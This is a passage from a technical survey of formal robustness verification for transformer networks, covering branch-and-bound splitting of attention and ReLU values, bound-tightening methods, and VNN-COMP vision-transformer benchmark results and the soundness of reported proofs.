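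BaBSR, the older score for ReLU networks, propagates backward only a short way from the split neuron, then drops the linear terms and scores the split by the remaining constant. This can favor the worse split. Suppose that splitting v gives the bound 3v + 1 on its worse half, and splitting another value w gives 0.5w + 0.5. If v and w can both be as low as −1, the bounds are −2 and 0, so w is the better choice. Comparing only the constants, 1 and 0.5, would select v.

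In tests on two networks without attention, the choice of score made a large difference for strongly curved functions and a small one for ReLU. On a four-layer network with sine activations, replacing a generalized BaBSR with the shortcut score raised the number of verified instances from 9 to 56 out of 100. On a ReLU network, 45.6 and 46.0 per cent of 1,000 instances were verified with the two scores.

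### Complete only in the limit

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) presents branching as the way to make bound propagation complete. Attention contains exponentials and products, and no finite number of splits makes the bounds on these exact, so for attention the method is complete only in the limit.

Once the inputs to every nonlinear step have narrow enough ranges, each plane is close to the function it replaces. Later layers can magnify the remaining errors, but only by a limited factor for a fixed network and a bounded region. If the minimum margin is positive, branch-and-bound therefore finds a proof after finitely many splits.

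This argument holds only if the verifier eventually splits every relevant value, and a score that always picks the most promising candidate does not ensure that. The multipliers β must also be well chosen, because otherwise the bound on a piece still covers inputs outside it.

If the property is false, the pool never empties, because a piece that contains a counterexample cannot have a positive bound, however small it becomes. GenBaB's loop can only prove properties, so disproving one requires a separate search such as a PGD attack.

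The required number of pieces can be very large. A product's largest error is a quarter of the rectangle's area, so reducing the error from 1 to 0.01 takes at least 100 rectangles, whether the verifier splits x, y or both. An exponential's error shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so about ten intervals reduce it by the same factor. When the verifier splits several values, the numbers of pieces multiply, and halving each of 30 values gives over a billion combinations. The search would reach any realistic time limit long before that, so a useful result depends on a few splits having a large effect.

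GenBaB also saves time by updating only the range of v after splitting it and leaving all other intermediate bounds unchanged. These bounds remain valid because a range that holds for the whole problem also holds for part of it. However, they are wider than necessary, which makes each split less effective.

In the worked example, y = 1 + x cannot exceed 1 on the half with x ≤ 0, but GenBaB would keep the range of y at [0, 2]. The bound on the margin would then be −0.07, and the verifier would have to split again. If it updated the range to [0, 1], the bound would be 0.10 and the first split would be enough.

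The guarantee still holds in the limit if the verifier keeps the old ranges, because it can split y directly or narrow the range of x enough to compensate. Keeping them requires more pieces but less work on each one. Updating every range would require a separate bound computation for each value in the later layers, while a subproblem with fixed ranges needs about as much memory as an ordinary run of the network. Fixed ranges also make the shortcut score quick to compute, since a split changes the planes only in the steps that directly use v.

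### Splitting the network's inputs

A verifier can also divide the input region into smaller boxes and recompute every range inside the network for each box, which narrows the ranges of queries, keys, scores and weights together. If x in the worked example were the network's input, splitting its range at 0 would also narrow y, and that one split would complete the proof.

Whether input splitting is practical depends mainly on the number of inputs. For a linear function of five equally weighted inputs with equal ranges, halving the range of one input narrows the function's range by 10 per cent. With the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, the reduction is less than 0.02 per cent. Halving every input once produces 32 boxes for five inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for the image. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) dismisses input splitting as inefficient in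 high dimensions and splits only ReLUs.

Tools often choose between splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs according to the problem. The developers of α,β-CROWN turn on input splitting in their published settings for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, as reproduced in MathWorks documentation. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

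Some transformers also have very few inputs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark called cGAN, built from image generators. Each generator receives a distance and four noise values and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs.

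The property requires the estimated distance to stay close to the requested one when all five inputs vary within small ranges. A proof covers every picture the generator can produce from those ranges, but not arbitrary changes to the pixels. It shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other, since both could have the same error in distance.

The benchmark has eight networks, a mix of convolutional networks and vision transformers, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. They produce images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. The 21 instances have a total time limit of six hours, an average of about 17 minutes each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a verifier from Stony Brook University, each settled 20 of them, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues do not separate the results by architecture, so it is unclear how many of the eight proofs concern transformers.

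The networks in LinearizeNN, an aircraft-taxiing benchmark with four inputs, probably contain no softmax attention, although their overview also lists vision transformers among them. A verifier called Bright solved all 60 instances in the benchmark, and it supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations.

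## How much does splitting add, and does it come from attention?

GenBaB can split any value that feeds a nonlinear step, including query entries and softmax weights. But the transformers it was tested on also contain ordinary ReLUs, which α,β-CROWN could already split, so a gain from branch-and-bound might not come from attention.

### Four small vision transformers

Shi and colleagues trained four vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with one or two layers and three or six attention heads. Verification usually fails on ordinarily trained networks unless ε is much smaller, so they trained each network against PGD attacks with ε = 1/255 and verified it at the same radius. They removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and every image on which a PGD attack succeeded, and kept at most 100 of the rest per network. This left 300 images, each with a time limit of 300 seconds on one GTX 1080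 Ti, a graphics card from 2017.

| Images proved robust | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, no splitting | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 22 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting only ReLUs | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 | 235 |
| GenBaB, splitting everything | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 | 242 |
| Images tested | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 | 300 |

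Splitting raises the share of images certified from 7 to 81 per cent. Part of this jump comes from the choice of images, since Shi and colleagues had already used plain CROWN to remove those that need no splitting. They do not report how many they removed, so the share of all CIFAR-10 images that GenBaB can certify is unknown. DeepT's count also excludes these easy images, so its two proofs are a poor measure of its overall strength. For the 58 images that GenBaB leaves undecided, either the network is robust and the bounds are too loose to prove it, or the attack missed a counterexample.

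Each network also has its own set of images, so the columns are not comparable. The fact that GenBaB verifies 90 per cent of the images for the two-layer network with three heads and 73 per cent for the one-layer network does not mean that the deeper network is easier to verify.

### Splitting only the ReLUs

The third row of the table is an ablation in which Shi and colleagues allowed splits only at ReLUs. It proves 235 images, 97 per cent of GenBaB's total. Plain CROWN proves none of these images by construction. Tuning the slopes of the linear bounds adds 22 proofs, splitting ReLUs adds 213, and splitting everything else adds seven.

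Those seven extra images may not come from splitting in attention, because GenBaB can also split the inputs to the networks' squares and square roots, which probably belong to normalization layers. The ablation also compares only totals, so GenBaB may have verified more than seven images that ReLU splitting could not, and missed a few that ReLU splitting could verify.

The comparison also adds attention splits last, so they get credit only for images that ReLU splits cannot settle. The two kinds of split might verify many of the same images, but Shi and colleagues did not test this by splitting only attention values. Both versions also used tuned product planes, which removed some of the loss in attention before any splitting began, so attention splits might have added more with fixed planes.

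Shi and colleagues ran the ReLU-only version with two methods of choosing which ReLU to split, and both gave the same four counts. One was their own shortcut score, and the other was Filtered Smart Branching, an older method that computes actual bounds for a shortlist of candidates. The choice did matter on a benchmark of networks that plan the output of power plants, where Filtered Smart Branching proved 18 instances, the shortcut score 21, and GenBaB all 22 that were possible.

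The identical counts suggest that the remaining error in the vision transformers lies mostly outside the ReLUs. GenBaB can split values there, but it adds only seven proofs to the 235 and leaves 65 images open. So attention may well be blocking the remaining proofs, even though splitting it rarely completes one within 300 seconds.

Shi and colleagues report running times for these networks only as curves showing how many proofs finish within each time limit. They avoid averages because a verifier that also proves hard images takes longer on average than one that proves only easy ones. Building GenBaB's lookup table takes 746 seconds, or about 8 to 11 seconds per image when spread over the images tested here. ReLU-only splitting does not need the table.

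### Why one ReLU split achieves more

If a ReLU's input ranges over an interval of width w centred on zero, the upper line is w/4 above the function at zero. For a product of two factors that each range over an interval of width w, the largest error of the better plane is w²/4. At w = 0.1, these errors are 0.025 and 0.0025, and at w = 0.01 they are 0.0025 and 0.000025.

Splitting a ReLU at zero removes all of its error, while splitting one factor of a product removes only half of the product's error. Attention has far more products than the network has ReLUs, so its total error can still be large, but that total is made up of thousands of small errors, and each split affects only a few of them. This probably explains why nearly all of the improvement from splitting at ε = 1/255 comes from ReLU splits.

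The balance should shift as ranges get wider, because a product's error grows with the square of the width. At w = 1 the two errors are equal. Larger perturbations widen the ranges, and so do additional layers, because each layer's bounds are computed from the already loose bounds of the previous layer. Attention splits may therefore matter more in deeper networks or with larger perturbations. Shi and colleagues tested their vision transformers only at ε = 1/255 and with at most two layers.

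### Networks without ReLUs to split

Many transformers have no ReLUs. GPT-2 uses the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth function of similar shape, as Ataei notes. A verifier for such a network can only split curved functions. Experiments by Shi and colleagues on other architectures give some idea of how well this works. The table includes long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read their input in steps and multiply pairs of uncertain values, as attention does.

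| Network | Proved without splitting | Proved by GenBaB | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sine, 4 × 100 neurons | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| Fully connected, GELU, 4 × 100 neurons | 44 | 82 | 100 |
| Fully connected, GELU, 4 × 500 neurons | 27 | 39 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 hidden neurons | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 hidden neurons | 9 | 14 | 100 |
| LSTM, MNIST, 32 hidden neurons | 82 | 84 | 98 |

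Splitting adds 56 proofs for the smaller sine network, so curvature alone does not stop it from helping. The gains for LSTMs are much smaller, which fits the idea that splitting helps less with products than with functions of one variable. Another possible reason is that LSTMs apply the same nonlinear steps repeatedly, so loose bounds build up.

Shi and colleagues also ran GenBaB on the three MNIST attention networks that Wei and colleagues had used to test their softmax bounds. The table gives the number of images proved out of 500.

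| Method | Small | Medium | Big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues | 406 | 358 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, no splitting | 444 | 388 | 176 |
| GenBaB | 450 | 455 | 232 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 463 | 479 | 482 |

The first row matches the LSE* results at ε = 5/256, or about 0.0195. Shi and colleagues give their radius as 0.02. If 0.02 is exact, GenBaB had a slightly harder task.

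Splitting adds 6, 67 and 56 proofs. GenBaB comes within 13 images of the limit on the small network but leaves 250 images unresolved on the big one. On the big network, the softmax bounds alone also verify 30 more images than α,β-CROWN without splitting. Combining them with branch-and-bound might therefore help further, but Shi and colleagues did not try this.

It is unclear where the 129 extra proofs come from, because there is no ReLU-only result for these attention networks. Shi and colleagues write in the main text that only the vision transformers and power-plant networks in their experiments contain ReLUs. If that statement covers the attention networks, they have no ReLUs, and all 129 proofs come from splitting other nonlinear steps. But it may not cover them, because the appendix also tests an ordinary ReLU network, so the statement evidently does not apply to everything there.

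Splitting added less on the small attention blocks that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used to test Vertex-CROWN. Across the two settings compared earlier, branch-and-bound proved only one more of the 48 instances than α-CROWN did without splitting. They mention domain splitting but do not specify whether the verifier split inputs or values inside attention.

### Passing a split on to other ranges

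Attention splits could be weak partly because GenBaB keeps outdated ranges after each split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates those ranges with little computation.

The method reuses linear functions of the inputs that the verifier has already computed. Suppose the verifier splits a value v at p and considers the half with v ≥ p. One of these functions is never below v, so on this half it must also be at least p. This gives a linear inequality on the inputs, and the verifier can recompute the range of any other value using only inputs that satisfy it.

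For example, let two inputs ξ₁ and ξ₂ vary in [−1, 1], and let the lower bound on some key entry be 2ξ₁ + ξ₂. Its minimum is −3. If a split elsewhere implies that ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≥ 0, the minimum rises to −1, at ξ₁ = −1 and ξ₂ = 1. Zhou and colleagues find this minimum without a general linear-programming solver. They introduce one multiplier β ≥ 0 for the inequality and maximize

D(β) = −|2 − β| − |1 − β|

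This function is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, so checking those two points is enough. With n inputs there are at most n such points, and sorting them takes about n log n steps. When there are several inequalities, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds using the commercial solver Gurobi, which was limited to ten iterations, and the bounds were similarly accurate.

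A faster variant shrinks the box of possible inputs and re-evaluates every stored linear function over the smaller box. It doesn't tighten any bounds in this example, because ξ₁ and ξ₂ can each still take any value in [−1, 1]. It probably doesn't help with most splits in an image network either, because the inequality involves thousands of pixel values and hardly restricts any one of them.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a vision transformer from the verification competition. Branch-and-bound proved 59.0 per cent of the instances without updating the ranges and 61.0 per cent with the updates. The updates cut the average time for a proof from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds and the number of subproblems by nearly 45 per cent. In this test, they therefore saved a lot of time but added few proofs. The results do not show how many of the splits were inside attention.

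### Writing products with ReLUs

If splitting attention adds little, another option is to apply methods that work for ReLUs to attention. Liu and colleagues do this for products, using new ReLUs to describe which of two McCormick planes is tighter. These ReLUs exist only in the verifier's calculation, and the method does not involve the ones in the networks' feed-forward layers.

With U₁ and U₂ as the product's upper planes, the formula given earlier for the lower planes L₁ and L₂ extends to both sides:

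L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁) ≤ xy ≤ U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

To make both sides linear, the verifier needs only a line αz below each ReLU(z), with α between 0 and 1. This is also true on the right, because the ReLU there has a minus sign. The verifier never uses the ReLU's upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

Methods for choosing α in ReLU networks therefore apply directly. Setting α = 0 gives the fixed planes of 2020, and α = 1 gives the opposite pair. The optimizing version, o-BuFFeT, computes a lower bound M on the margin and uses gradient steps to reduce log(1 + exp(−M)), stopping once M is positive. In one example plotted by Liu and colleagues, the fixed planes give a negative bound, and o-BuFFeT needs about 800 steps to reach a positive one.

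GenBaB tunes the same family of planes, so the new derivation does not produce tighter ones. Liu and colleagues compare their radii only with those of the 2020 verifier. Their gains of up to 3.6 times therefore measure how much tuning can improve on fixed planes and do not establish an advantage over GenBaB, with or without splitting.

To find each certified radius, the program started at 0.01, doubled the radius until verification failed, and then repeatedly halved the remaining interval. o-BuFFeT found a smaller radius than the fixed planes in only one of the 1,400 tasks. The quicker rule, r-BuFFeT, did worse than the fixed planes in a few tasks on six-layer Yelp networks and TinyBERT. The table gives the average time in seconds to find a radius.

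| Model | SST, fixed planes | SST, o-BuFFeT | Yelp, fixed planes | Yelp, o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 5.8 | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 14.7 | 0.17 | 13.0 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 101.7 | 0.92 | 77.6 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 973.5 | 8.05 | 673.4 |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 | 281.1 | 2.3 | 175.4 |

From two layers on, the ratio between the two times shows no clear increase with depth.

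### What ReLU methods cannot remove

Verifiers for ReLU networks can also split, and Liu and colleagues suggest that more ReLU methods may carry over to transformers. Splitting the new ReLUs would probably achieve little by itself. In the earlier worked example, the margin is 0.6 + xy, with x in [−1, 1] and y = 1 + x. The lower planes for xy are −y and 2x + y − 2, so the ReLU to split is ReLU(2x + 2y − 2), whose input is zero at x = 0. The verifier uses −y where x ≤ 0 and 2x + y − 2 where x ≥ 0, and the minimum on each half is −1, at x = 0.

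The lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.40 on both halves, the same as before the split. This split only fixes which plane is higher, and tuning had already found the best mixture of the two. Splitting x itself at 0 and computing new planes gives bounds of 0.60 and −0.07. Improving the bound requires narrower ranges for the factors, which the new ReLUs do not provide unless the verifier also updates them.

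Tuning has a limit of its own. Ataei proves that methods that bound one operation at a time add up the worst cases of the separate operations, even when no input can produce them together. Consider

ξ₁ξ₂ + ξ₂ξ₃ − ξ₁ξ₃

with all three variables in [−1, 1]. Each term can reach 1, but the sum never exceeds 1, because at most two of the terms can be positive at any corner of the box.

Every valid upper plane for one of these terms is at least 1 high at the centre of its square. The three planes therefore add up to at least 3 where all the variables are zero, so tuning them cannot bring the upper bound below 3. Splitting ξ₁ at 0 lowers the bound to 2 on both halves, which is still twice the true maximum.

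## What does the competition's vision-transformer benchmark test, and who solves it?

Most of the comparisons so far come from the methods' developers, who chose the networks, images and hardware themselves. The annual VNN-COMP competition has run rival verifiers on the same tasks since 2020. Its vision-transformer benchmark, vit_2023, first appeared in 2023 and was still in use in 2026.

### Rules and scoring

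An instance consists of a network in ONNX format, a property and a time limit. The property is written in VNN-LIB, a format that describes what a violation would look like. The organizers run every tool on equally priced rented Amazon machines, and each team chooses between a machine with a graphics card and one with more processor cores. Under the 2026 rules set out by Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing, with no bonus for speed. The organizers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks.

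One wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. But the organizers usually do not know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input, and the organizers run the network on it. If the input violates the property, the tool that reported a proof loses points. A false proof therefore goes unpenalized unless another tool finds a counterexample.

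Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed region, with no margin for rounding. A tool still gets its 10 points if the network's outputs fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001, but such a counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

In 2024 the organizers divided the benchmarks into two tracks, as described in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024). The regular track includes every benchmark that at least half the participants vote for, and the extended track includes any other benchmark that receives at least one vote. The vision-transformer benchmark was in the extended track in 2025 and moved to the regular track in 2026, so it now counts towards the main ranking.

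### Two small networks

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which developed from Shi and colleagues' work on GenBaB. It contains two networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, each with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Each network's name includes its training method, number of layers, number of heads and patch size.

| | PGD_2_3_16 | IBP_3_3_8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
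| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Softmax weights per image | 96 | 2,304 |
| ε during training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the interval-bound loss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 pixels, so the first network's 16-pixel patches form a 2 × 2 grid and the second's 8-pixel patches form a 4 × 4 grid. Every patch attends to every patch, including itself, so each head computes 4² = 16 attention weights per layer in the first network and 16² = 256 in the second.

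Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and whose final value determines the class. Ladner and colleagues do not mention one when describing these networks. With a class token, each softmax would have 5 or 17 inputs instead of 4 or 16, and the networks would compute 150 and 2,601 weights, respectively.

The designers trained both networks mainly on images altered by PGD attacks. For IBP_3_3_8, they added a small penalty based on interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries intervals through the network. The penalty grows when those intervals allow a wrong answer, so training favours networks that are easy to bound. The designers also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which uses fixed constants after training, so the verifier doesn't have to handle division by an uncertain quantity.

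The benchmark tests local robustness at ε = 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, with all 3,072 colour values of an image free to change. IBP_3_3_8 was trained with this radius, and PGD_2_3_16 with twice this radius.

Each of the two networks comes with 100 images, and the verifier has 100 seconds per image, or 5.6 hours in total. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, so the limit for 200 images could not have exceeded 108 seconds each.

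### What the filter removes

Before choosing the benchmark's 200 images, the designers filtered the CIFAR-10 test set much as Shi and colleagues did in their own experiments. They removed images that a plain CROWN-like method could easily verify or that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each could break. For each network, they then drew 100 of the remaining images at random.

The share of instances a tool proves is therefore not the network's certified accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Two invented networks show how far apart these figures can be. Each is tested on 1,000 images, and a verifier proves robustness for 60 per cent of the images that pass the filter.

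| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified or broken by the attack | 500 | 500 |
| Proved by plain CROWN | 400 | 50 |
| Left after the filter | 100 | 450 |
| Proved out of those left | 60 | 270 |
| Certified accuracy | 46% | 32% |

The benchmark result would be 60 per cent for both. Computing certified accuracy requires the sizes of the groups that the filter removed, which Ladner and colleagues do not give for the two vision transformers. The published figures provide only an upper limit, because certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which is about 60 per cent for one network and 62 per cent for the other.

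The filter also affects comparisons between tools. Most verifiers would presumably prove many of the images that CROWN verifies easily, so including them would raise every count and shrink the relative differences. With them excluded, the benchmark measures how much a tool can do beyond a basic linear bound.

The benchmark excludes images that an attack can break, which leaves almost no instances to falsify. No tool reported a counterexample on it in 2025 or 2026, so the penalty for false proofs never applied. For its CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same team kept about 18 per cent of instances with known counterexamples to expose unsound tools.

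### Four years of entries

Of the seven teams in the 2023 competition, only α,β-CROWN and Marabou entered the vision-transformer benchmark (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). Marabou, a verifier from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, turned out to be unsound on these networks, and its developers left the benchmark off their list of benchmarks in 2024.

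*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools proved instances in 2025. Six did so in 2026. The table shows how many of the 200 images each tool reported as proved.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | – | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 123 |
| Vibecheck | – | 111 |
| PyRAT | 83 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 63 |
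| n2v | – | 20 |

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, is the only tool with a perfect count. That count is doubtful because ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds for every image, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not prove. Excluding ACT, the best result is about 60 per cent in both years.

All three tools that competed in both years produced proofs for fewer images in 2026. The images may have changed, so the drop does not mean that the tools got worse. The organizers evidently drew new instances for some benchmarks. On TLLVerifyBench, for example, the best tools settled all 32 instances in both years, with 15 proofs and 17 counterexamples in 2025 but 20 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 2026.

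NeuralSAT's count fell from 67 to 63, although its developers list the same version of their code for both years. If the listing is correct, the drop of four must come from the images, the machines or chance, and it gives a rough idea of how much these can change a count. α,β-CROWN's count fell by only two. PyRAT's fell by 13, and its team had also switched from a machine with 64 processor cores to one with a graphics card.

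The top scores show little sign of improving. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers added Clip-and-Verify, which saved time but yielded few extra proofs in the tests described earlier. The competition results of 62.5 and 61.5 per cent are close to the 61.0 per cent that Zhou and colleagues reported in those tests.

GenBaB verified 81 per cent of the images in Shi and colleagues' experiments on vision transformers, where it had 300 seconds per image instead of the competition's 100, though on an older graphics card. The networks and images also differed, and as the invented example shows, the share of images verified depends heavily on which ones the filter keeps.

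ACT's count also changed the scores of the other tools. Scores are scaled so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points. With ACT included, α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points and Vibecheck 55.5. Without ACT, they would have received 100 and 90.2. Both would have gained a similar amount, so the overall ranking would not have changed. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 points, and Vibecheck came second with 2,279.

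### How the tools handle attention

Most tool developers say little about softmax in their competition entries. α,β-CROWN is the exception, because Shi and colleagues published its method for handling attention, GenBaB, separately. The α,β-CROWN developers introduced splitting for general nonlinear functions the same year they proposed the benchmark.

PyRAT uses zonotopes. Its developers list softmax among the functions it encloses precisely, as they did in 2023, when they did not enter PyRAT in the vision-transformer benchmark. They do not mention splitting values inside attention.

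PyRAT's running times suggest that it needed splitting for most of its proofs in 2026. Nine proofs took almost exactly 1.6 seconds each, and another 18 took about 3 seconds each. Such uniform times probably mean that a single pass through the network was enough. The other 43 took up to 96 seconds, so they probably needed splits. DeepT, which also uses zonotopes but does not split, verified only two of Shi and colleagues' 300 filtered images.

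NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows its search method from programs that solve logic puzzles with true-or-false variables. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, it records the reason as a new rule and never tries that combination again. A second component computes bounds on the network to detect contradictions, but the developers do not explain how it bounds softmax. They emphasize that NeuralSAT needs no tuning for particular benchmarks, whereas some other tools use different settings for each one.

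Vibecheck came second among the tools with credible results in its first competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, an exact solver for mixed-integer problems and branch-and-bound on a graphics card. Wehbe and Bak mention tuned slopes for ReLUs but do not say how Vibecheck bounds softmax or whether it splits attention values. Its 111 proofs are 90 per cent of α,β-CROWN's total, so a small team with a coding agent nearly matched a verifier that several universities had developed over years, though Vibecheck uses some of the published methods behind α,β-CROWN.

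n2v, developed at Vanderbilt University, can enclose a network's values in several ways, including zonotopes and star sets. A star set is like a zonotope whose noise terms must also satisfy linear inequalities. n2v's 20 proofs on the vision transformers include all 18 that PyRAT finished in about 3 seconds, but n2v took 40 to 48 seconds for each. It probably also makes a single pass without splitting. n2v has a statistical mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and Ladner and colleagues do not say which mode produced the 20 results.

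Two further tools, NNV and SuperSimple, entered the benchmark in 2026 and proved none of its instances. NNV is the older MATLAB program on which n2v is based. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and leaves the instance unsolved if none of these settles it.

SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics card and may have run out of time, so its failure doesn't show that every image in the benchmark needs splitting. Tuned slopes alone were enough to verify 22 of Shi and colleagues' images.

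### Which network is harder?

Ladner and colleagues also list each tool's time on each instance, with the instances numbered from 0 to 199. The first hundred probably belong to PGD_2_3_16 and the second hundred to IBP_3_3_8. Every tool's fastest proofs take longer in the second hundred, and IBP_3_3_8 should take longer to verify because it has more layers and patches.

| Tool | Proved, 0–99 | Proved, 100–199 | Fastest proof, 0–99 | Fastest proof, 100–199 |
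|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | about 55 | about 68 | 1.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Vibecheck | 52 | 59 | 2.7 s | 3.2 s |
| PyRAT | 23 | 47 | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| NeuralSAT | 44 | 19 | 13.9 s | 15.9 s |
| n2v | 0 | 20 | – | 40.0 s |

If this assignment is right, four of the five tools proved more images for the larger network. That network has one more layer and 24 times as many softmax weights, so size alone does not determine how hard a transformer is to verify. The interval penalty in its training is a likely reason, since it favors tight bounds. PyRAT's count doubles and n2v's rises from 0 to 20, which suggests that the penalty helps most when a tool relies on a single pass or on few splits. But the two networks differ in too many ways for the benchmark to isolate the effect of training.

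The difference is less certain for the two leading tools. With only 100 images per network, a gap as small as Vibecheck's 52 against 59 could easily be due to chance. The filter may also distort the comparison. If CROWN could easily verify more images for IBP_3_3_8, the filter removed more of that network's images, and these counts understate how easy the network is to verify overall.

The larger network takes more time. In the first hundred instances, α,β-CROWN finished at least 40 proofs in under 4 seconds, and nearly all the others took between 22 and 55 seconds. In the second hundred, at least 20 proofs took longer than 20 seconds, and the slowest of these took about 71 seconds.

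NeuralSAT is the only tool that did better on the smaller network, and the time limit explains part of this. On the larger network, 13 of its 19 proofs took about 16 seconds and the other six took 98 to 99.4 seconds. It would have lost those six under a slightly shorter limit and might have completed several more under a longer one.

More time would probably help Vibecheck less. Its slowest proof on either network took 72 seconds, so it completed no proofs in the last 28 seconds and left 89 images unresolved. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also fail on largely the same images. Vibecheck proved 52 of the first hundred images, and α,β-CROWN proved at least 48 of those 52. ACT was the only tool to solve about 45 of the first hundred.

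## Can the reported proofs be trusted?

The competition penalizes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and on the vision-transformer benchmark the filter had already removed nearly every image with a known counterexample. In 2026, a program that answered "unsat" 200 times without reading the networks would have received full marks.

The benchmark's designers now warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems, in a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. The designers' 2023 description did not include this warning.

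The rules also reward unsound methods when their answers happen to be right. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these verdicts unsound. They still helped SobolBox earn full marks on two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench, where it received credit for 79 proofs.

### Marabou in 2023

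Marabou computed bounds on the network's values and then used the solver Gurobi to search the region for an input that violates the property. If Gurobi returns "infeasible", no such input exists and the property holds. Marabou reported proofs for all 200 images this way, while α,β-CROWN proved 79. No tool found a counterexample, so Marabou received no penalty.

After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's results were unsound. Gurobi could return "infeasible" on problems of this kind even when a counterexample existed. Brix and colleagues attribute the error to Gurobi, but *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's developers suspected a bug in the interaction with Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems, and that the exact cause remained unknown.

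The error left Marabou without valid proofs for its 200 verdicts, but α,β-CROWN proved 79 of the same properties, and many of the others may also hold.

The error affected the ranking. Marabou finished second with 594.1 points, ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0. Without the 100 points from this benchmark, Marabou would have come fourth. In their December 2023 report, Brix and colleagues left the 200 proofs in the results table and noted that a later version might change them.

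### ACT in 2026

ACT's perfect count in 2026 follows the same pattern. It took about a second per image and received no penalty.

ACT stands for Abstract Constraint Transformation. Its developers, Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, describe a front end that translates the network and property into a common internal form, and a back end that computes bounds and refines them by branch-and-bound. They do not explain in their competition entry how ACT bounds softmax.

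The filter had removed the easy images, so proving every remaining image so quickly would take unusually tight bounds. ACT's other results show no sign of such bounds. It received credit for proofs on ten other benchmarks, but it did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Networks | Proved by ACT | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
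| vit_2023 | Vision transformers | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual image classifiers | 35 | 127 |
| safeNLP | Small sentence classifiers | 139 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 132 | 139 |
| SAT ReLU | Logic formulas written as networks | 1 | 50 |
| Distribution shift | Image generator plus digit classifier | 64 | 64 |

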